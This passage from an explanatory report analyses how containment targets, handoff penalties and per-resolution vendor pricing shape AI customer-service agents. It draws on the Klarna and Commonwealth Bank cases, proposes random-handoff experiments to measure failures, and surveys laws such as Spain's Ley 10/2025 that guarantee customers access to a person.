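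### Why nothing pulls the penalty back

Staff savings appear in the support budget within weeks, but only $9 of the $40 failure cost, the part for repeat contacts, clearly falls on that budget. The rest comes later and mostly outside it. A manager who looks only at the support budget therefore sees a $12 cost for a handoff and a $9 cost for a failure, and will conclude that the agent should never hand over a contact, even one it has no hope of resolving.

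The containment rate doesn't correct this mistake, because a customer who gives up counts as contained. Here is a made-up count of 1,000 customers, each with a new problem, who reach a weaker agent than the bank's:

| What happened | Customers |
|---|---|
| The agent solved the problem | 560 |
| The agent failed, and the customer gave up for good | 150 |
| The agent failed, and the customer phoned later | 90 |
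| The agent failed, and the customer came back to the chat | 50 |
| Staff took over and solved the problem | 135 |
| Staff took over and didn't solve it | 15 |

Containment is 85%, but resolution is 69.5%, and the agent itself solved 56%. If the agent also does not escalate the 50 chats from returning customers, the log will show 1,050 contacts, 900 of them not escalated. Containment then rises to 85.7% because the agent failed those customers the first time.

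### What counts as contained or resolved

Calabrio's own page gives two meanings of containment. It first says that a contact is contained when the customer's issue is resolved without a transfer, and then lists abandoned chats among the contacts that a containment rate includes. An operator and a vendor can therefore agree on a target without agreeing on what it measures. The same 1,000 customers give four different success rates:

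| What counts as a success for the agent | Customers | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| No handoff | 850 | 85% |
| No handoff and no return to the chat | 800 | 80% |
| No handoff and no return by chat or phone | 710 | 71% |
| The problem was solved | 560 | 56% |

Aissist.io's *New 2026 Benchmark Maps AI Customer Service Performance Across Six Industries* (2026) estimates that the share of customers who never reach staff is 20 to 40 percentage points higher than the share whose problems are solved. The gap in the example is 29 points. Aissist.io sells AI support agents, and its estimate combines more than 40 sources of uneven quality, but it is hard to dispute that the first share is higher.

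Its remedy is weaker than its diagnosis. It recommends that buyers count a contact as resolved if it wasn't escalated and the customer didn't reply within a fixed period. That is roughly the measure in the second row of the table, so it still counts the 150 people who gave up and the 90 who phoned as resolved.

Differences in definition also make published rates hard to compare. Aissist.io reports that vendors advertise resolution rates of 67% to 90%, while the median across many companies is near 41%. It warns that some publishers call that 41% deflection instead of resolution. A bank that set its target at a vendor's 76% might be copying a rate that was defined differently and measured on easier contacts.

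Some in the industry now favor resolution over containment. In Knight's *Contact center AI shifts focus to resolution* (2026), the analyst Zeus Kerravala calls resolution and its quality "the new unit of value". But renaming the containment target "resolution" won't help if the operator still infers resolution from a customer's silence.

### What a vendor gains from each resolution

Per-resolution pricing gives the vendor a financial interest in how a resolution is defined. On terms like Intercom's $0.99 per outcome, a vendor would earn $792 if it could bill for the 800 customers in the table's second row, but $554 if it could bill only for the 560 whose problems it solved.

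A strict definition removes that $238, but the vendor still gains from keeping a contact with even a 1% chance of success, because it might earn $0.99 and would earn nothing from an ordinary handoff. If the attempt fails, the operator bears the $40.

The contract would have to deduct $2.31 for each failed contact to give the vendor the operator's 70% threshold. At a 70% chance of success, the vendor's expected gain (70% of $0.99) and expected loss (30% of $2.31) would then both be about 69 cents. The deduction is far smaller than $40 because the vendor gains far less from a success than the $12 the operator saves.

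A vendor may also lose its contract if its agent drives the operator's customers away, but that risk restrains the vendor only if the operator can detect the failures.

### Klarna

The Swedish payments company Klarna is one of the best-known operators to have changed course. It launched its AI assistant in February 2024. OpenAI, which supplies the model, reported that in the first month the assistant handled two-thirds of Klarna's service chats and satisfied customers as well as staff did. Repeat inquiries fell by 25%.

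In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and the result was "lower quality". Ivanova (2025), in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*, reports that the company was recruiting so that customers could always reach a person. In September he said Klarna had "over indexed" on cutting costs with AI, according to Reuters' *Europe's AI poster child Klarna taps the brakes on chatbots* (2025). That remark covered the whole company, including marketing and software.

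These statements are good evidence that Klarna's management gave cost too much weight. IBTimes UK's *AI Layoffs Backfire* goes further and says the company found that its chatbot struggled where customers needed judgment and empathy, but in the remarks it cites, Siemiatkowski blames the focus on cost.

Other accounts say Klarna was rehiring the staff it had replaced. Siemiatkowski had told CBS News that Klarna's support staff were employed by outside providers, not by Klarna. Ivanova reports that the new scheme had started with two freelancers and Klarna still called itself "AI-first".

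The role of Klarna's assistant kept growing after the supposed reversal. By November 2025 it was doing the work of 853 full-time staff, up from 700, and had saved about $60 million, according to CXM (2025). The size of the saving is open to question because, according to Fintech Takes, Klarna's customer service and operations costs fell by more in the year before the assistant launched ($47 million) than in the year it launched ($37 million).

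Nothing in the record shows that Klarna's agent kept customers too long before passing them to staff. The technology writer Gergely Orosz, who tested an early version, complained instead that it recited documentation and then handed him over quickly. CX Today's *Klarna Grapples with AI-Led Customer Service* notes that "lower quality" seems to contradict the company's steady satisfaction scores. Both could be true if service got worse for a minority with difficult problems, which an average can hide, but Klarna has not published figures that would show whether this happened.

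### Commonwealth Bank of Australia

In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs because of a new AI voice bot. It reversed the decision in August. The bank told Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, that it "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the roles "were not redundant".

The bank had claimed that the bot cut calls by 2,000 a week, according to Digital Watch's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after union pressure*. The Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* says that calls were rising, and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. The union, which had taken the bank to Australia's workplace tribunal over the figures, says management admitted it hadn't properly considered that the increase in calls would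 continue for months.

The case is better evidence of a staffing mistake than of a failed bot. The bank never said the bot failed, and the bot could have removed 2,000 calls a week while other causes added more than 2,000. A containment target makes the staffing mistake easy to make because the target is a percentage, and handoffs can rise even as containment improves. If containment rises from 65.7% to 70% while contacts rise from 1,000 to 1,200 a day, handoffs go up from 343 to 360. An operator that had already cut its staff would then be paying overtime.

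### High containment with good results

High containment can also come from a better agent. The strongest evidence is T-Tech's randomized test, in which containment rose to 80.8% while repeat contacts fell. Klarna's first month also suggests this, but the figures are a before-and-after comparison from OpenAI, its supplier, which doesn't explain how Klarna linked repeat inquiries.

IBTimes UK contrasts Klarna with Ingka, which runs most Ikea stores. Ingka's chatbot handled about 47% of inquiries, and the company retrained many of its staff as interior design advisers. That is a good use of the time an AI agent saves, but it isn't evidence about containment because the report doesn't include any measure of whether the chatbot solved customers' problems.

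### Why the obvious comparison misleads

To find out whether handoffs are worth their cost, an operator might compare the contacts staff received with those the agent kept. In this made-up example, each group has a known success rate and a rate the operator can't observe.

| | Contacts | Solved | If the other side had handled them |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent kept | 700 | 90% | Staff would have solved 95% |
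| The agent handed over | 300 | 70% | The agent would have solved 30% |

On the 300 contacts the agent handed off, staff's solve rate was 40 points higher than the agent's would have been. At $40 per failure, each $12 handoff avoided $16 in failure costs on average. On the other 700, staff would have added only 5 points, worth $2 per contact, so the agent was right to keep them. A manager who sees only the "Solved" column will think that the agent outperforms staff by 20 points and that the penalty should go up.

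The comparison fails because the agent sends the hard contacts to staff. Comparing ratings or repeat contacts has the same flaw, made worse because some customers are already angry when they reach staff. Matching contacts by topic and tone, as in the Taobao study, removes only the recorded differences between them.

### Finding failures among contained contacts

The cheapest check is to follow repeat contacts across every channel. Of the 1,000 customers counted, 140 came back after the agent failed, but chat logs would show only 50 of those returns. To find the rest, the operator has to link calls, emails and branch visits to the chats, taking the same precautions as when it estimates the failure cost.

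Even complete records of repeat contacts would miss the 150 customers who gave up for good. To find them, somebody has to review a random sample of contained contacts. In the example, 290 of the 850 contained contacts (34%) were unsolved. A sample of 400 would estimate that share to within about 5 percentage points. At five minutes per review, the sample would take about 33 hours and cost $1,000 at $30 an hour.

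The sample must be random, because complaints leave out customers who gave up and surveys leave out those who didn't answer. Reviewers need to check the account as well as the transcript, since a chat that ends with "your refund is on its way" is a failure if no refund arrives. If the records don't show whether the problem was solved, the bank can ask the customer. If the bank is comparing two penalties, reviewers shouldn't know which one applied to each chat.

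A review measures how often the agent fails, not how often it should have handed over.

### Random handoffs near the threshold

To learn what staff would have achieved, the operator can hand over a small random share of the contacts that the agent would have kept. The most useful contacts to test are close to the threshold, such as those the agent gives a 70% to 80% chance of success. Keeping one of these contacts costs about $10 on average and handing it over costs $12, so 500 random handoffs would cost the bank only about $1,000 extra.

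The bank then compares those contacts with 500 from the same range that the agent kept. Contacts were sent to staff at random, so the two groups should otherwise be alike. As before, a handoff is worthwhile only if staff's higher success rate saves more than $12 in failure costs.

Suppose staff solve 93% and the agent 74%. The 19-point difference is worth $7.60, less than $12, so the agent is right to keep these contacts. If it solves only 58%, the difference is worth $14 and the agent should hand them over. With 500 contacts in each group, the estimated difference is accurate to about 5 points, or $2.

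This test needs the agent's confidence to be accurate only for choosing the range. If the agent never states a probability, the bank can have it attempt recorded contacts several times. The contacts it hands over in some attempts but not others are probably near its threshold. The test is too small to show whether failures make customers leave, but the bank can run it continuously and combine the results.

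The reverse experiment, in which the agent keeps a few contacts it would have handed over, shows whether the penalty is too low. It puts customers at more risk, so it should leave out anyone who has asked for a person and any problem at least as serious as a blocked card.

### Testing several penalties

Random handoffs test only one penalty. To compare several, the operator can train versions of the agent with different penalties, such as $6, $12, $18 and $24, and assign customers to them at random. It should assign customers rather than contacts, so that returning customers get the same version and their repeat contacts count against the right penalty. If the agent's probabilities are reliable, the operator can change its cutoff instead of retraining it.

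The operator plots each version's total cost per contact against its containment. In the bank's example, the cost is lowest at 65.7% containment and stays within 5 cents of that minimum between 60% and 71%. At 90%, it is 99 cents above the minimum.

If the curve is still falling at the current penalty, the agent is handing over too much, and the bank should raise the penalty. A falling curve is a better reason to raise it than a missed containment target.

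The cost has to count each failure at its full $40. If it counts only the $9 that returns to the support budget, the cost curve falls all the way to 100% containment, and the test would seem to justify every round of the loop.

Detecting a small difference between penalties takes a lot of traffic. If the bank could tell which contacts failed, it would need about 26,000 contacts per version to distinguish reliably between the $12 penalty and the $16.61 that meets an 80% target, and about 3,000 per version to distinguish $12 from the $21.43 that meets a 90% target. A smaller operator can't measure differences of a few cents, so it should test a few widely spaced penalties.

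The results are useful only if they can change the penalty. One option is to charge the support budget $40 for every unsolved contact, estimating the number of these contacts from the rate in the random review. The manager who gains from fewer handoffs then also pays for the failures. Another option is to raise the penalty only when a measured cost or a staffing limit has changed, so that meeting one target isn't a reason to set a higher one.

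### Requests for a person

Requests for a person should be exempt from the penalty, as explained earlier, and so should any contact that the law or the bank's own procedures reserve for staff, such as a suspected fraud. The operator should also leave these handoffs out of the containment target. Otherwise the team can move closer to the target by making it harder for the agent to recognize requests for a person. Calabrio's list of bad contained contacts includes one in which a customer "shouts" for help and the bot doesn't understand.

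Spain has the most detailed of the laws discussed here. Its customer-service law, *Ley 10/2025, de 26 de diciembre* (2025), took effect on December 28, 2025, and KPMG (2026) notes that companies have until December 28, 2026, to adapt. The law covers basic services such as energy, telecoms and transport, as well as companies in any sector with at least 250 workers, more than €50 million in revenue or a balance sheet above €43 million.

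The law allows chatbots but bans them as the only channel. A customer must be able to ask for a person at any point in the conversation. Companies have to make sure that 95% of these requests reach someone, on average, in under three minutes, and they can't cut a customer off because the wait is long. A dissatisfied customer can then ask for a supervisor. The company also bears the burden of proving that it complied, so it needs a record of each request and of when a person answered.

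The law doesn't require a company to answer every call within three minutes, as Infobae's *Ya es oficial* (2026) explains. Some news reports simplify this, and the headline of Mora's *El Gobierno lo hace oficial* (2026) gives fines of up to €1 million for waits of more than three minutes. Banks are a partial exception. Financial rules take priority for them, the new law applies only where those rules leave gaps, and financial supervisors handle the penalties.

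The European Union may also adopt a right to reach a person in customer service, though a narrower one. The European Commission proposed it on November 11, 2026, as part of a Digital Fairness Act. Kennedy van der Laan's *European Commission Publishes Proposal For The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the right would apply to problems in an ongoing contract when other means are not effective. An AI agent could therefore try to solve the problem first, whereas in Spain the customer can refuse that attempt.

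The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on the text. The rules would apply 12 months after they enter into force, according to William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026). The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* reports that a related change would let the Commission fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover.

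US Congress' *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025* (2025) would require companies to disclose at the start of a contact that they are using AI, and to immediately transfer customers to a person in the United States if they ask. Each company would certify to the Federal Trade Commission every year whether it had complied. Senators Gallego and Justice introduced the bill in July 2025, and it had not moved past committee by June 2026, according to bill tracker WTFVote's *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025* (2025).

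| Law | Status in December 2026 | When the customer can reach a person |
|---|---|---|
| Spain, Ley 10/2025 | In force, with a compliance deadline of December 28, 2026 | On request at any moment, usually within three minutes |
| California, AB 1609 | Passed, takes effect January 1, 2027 | On request in business hours, within 15 minutes or by appointment |
| EU, Digital Fairness Act | Proposed November 11, 2026 | When other means fail to solve a problem in an ongoing contract |
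| US, Keep Call Centers in America Act | In Senate committee at last report, June 2026 | Immediately on request |

If a Spanish operator's agent fills the queue with contacts it could have solved, customers who ask for a person will wait longer than the three-minute limit. The operator can put those customers at the front of the queue and, when the wait approaches the limit, raise the penalty on every other handoff. Before launch, the operator should test the rule on real customer messages, including angry and misspelled ones, and count every missed request for a person as an error.
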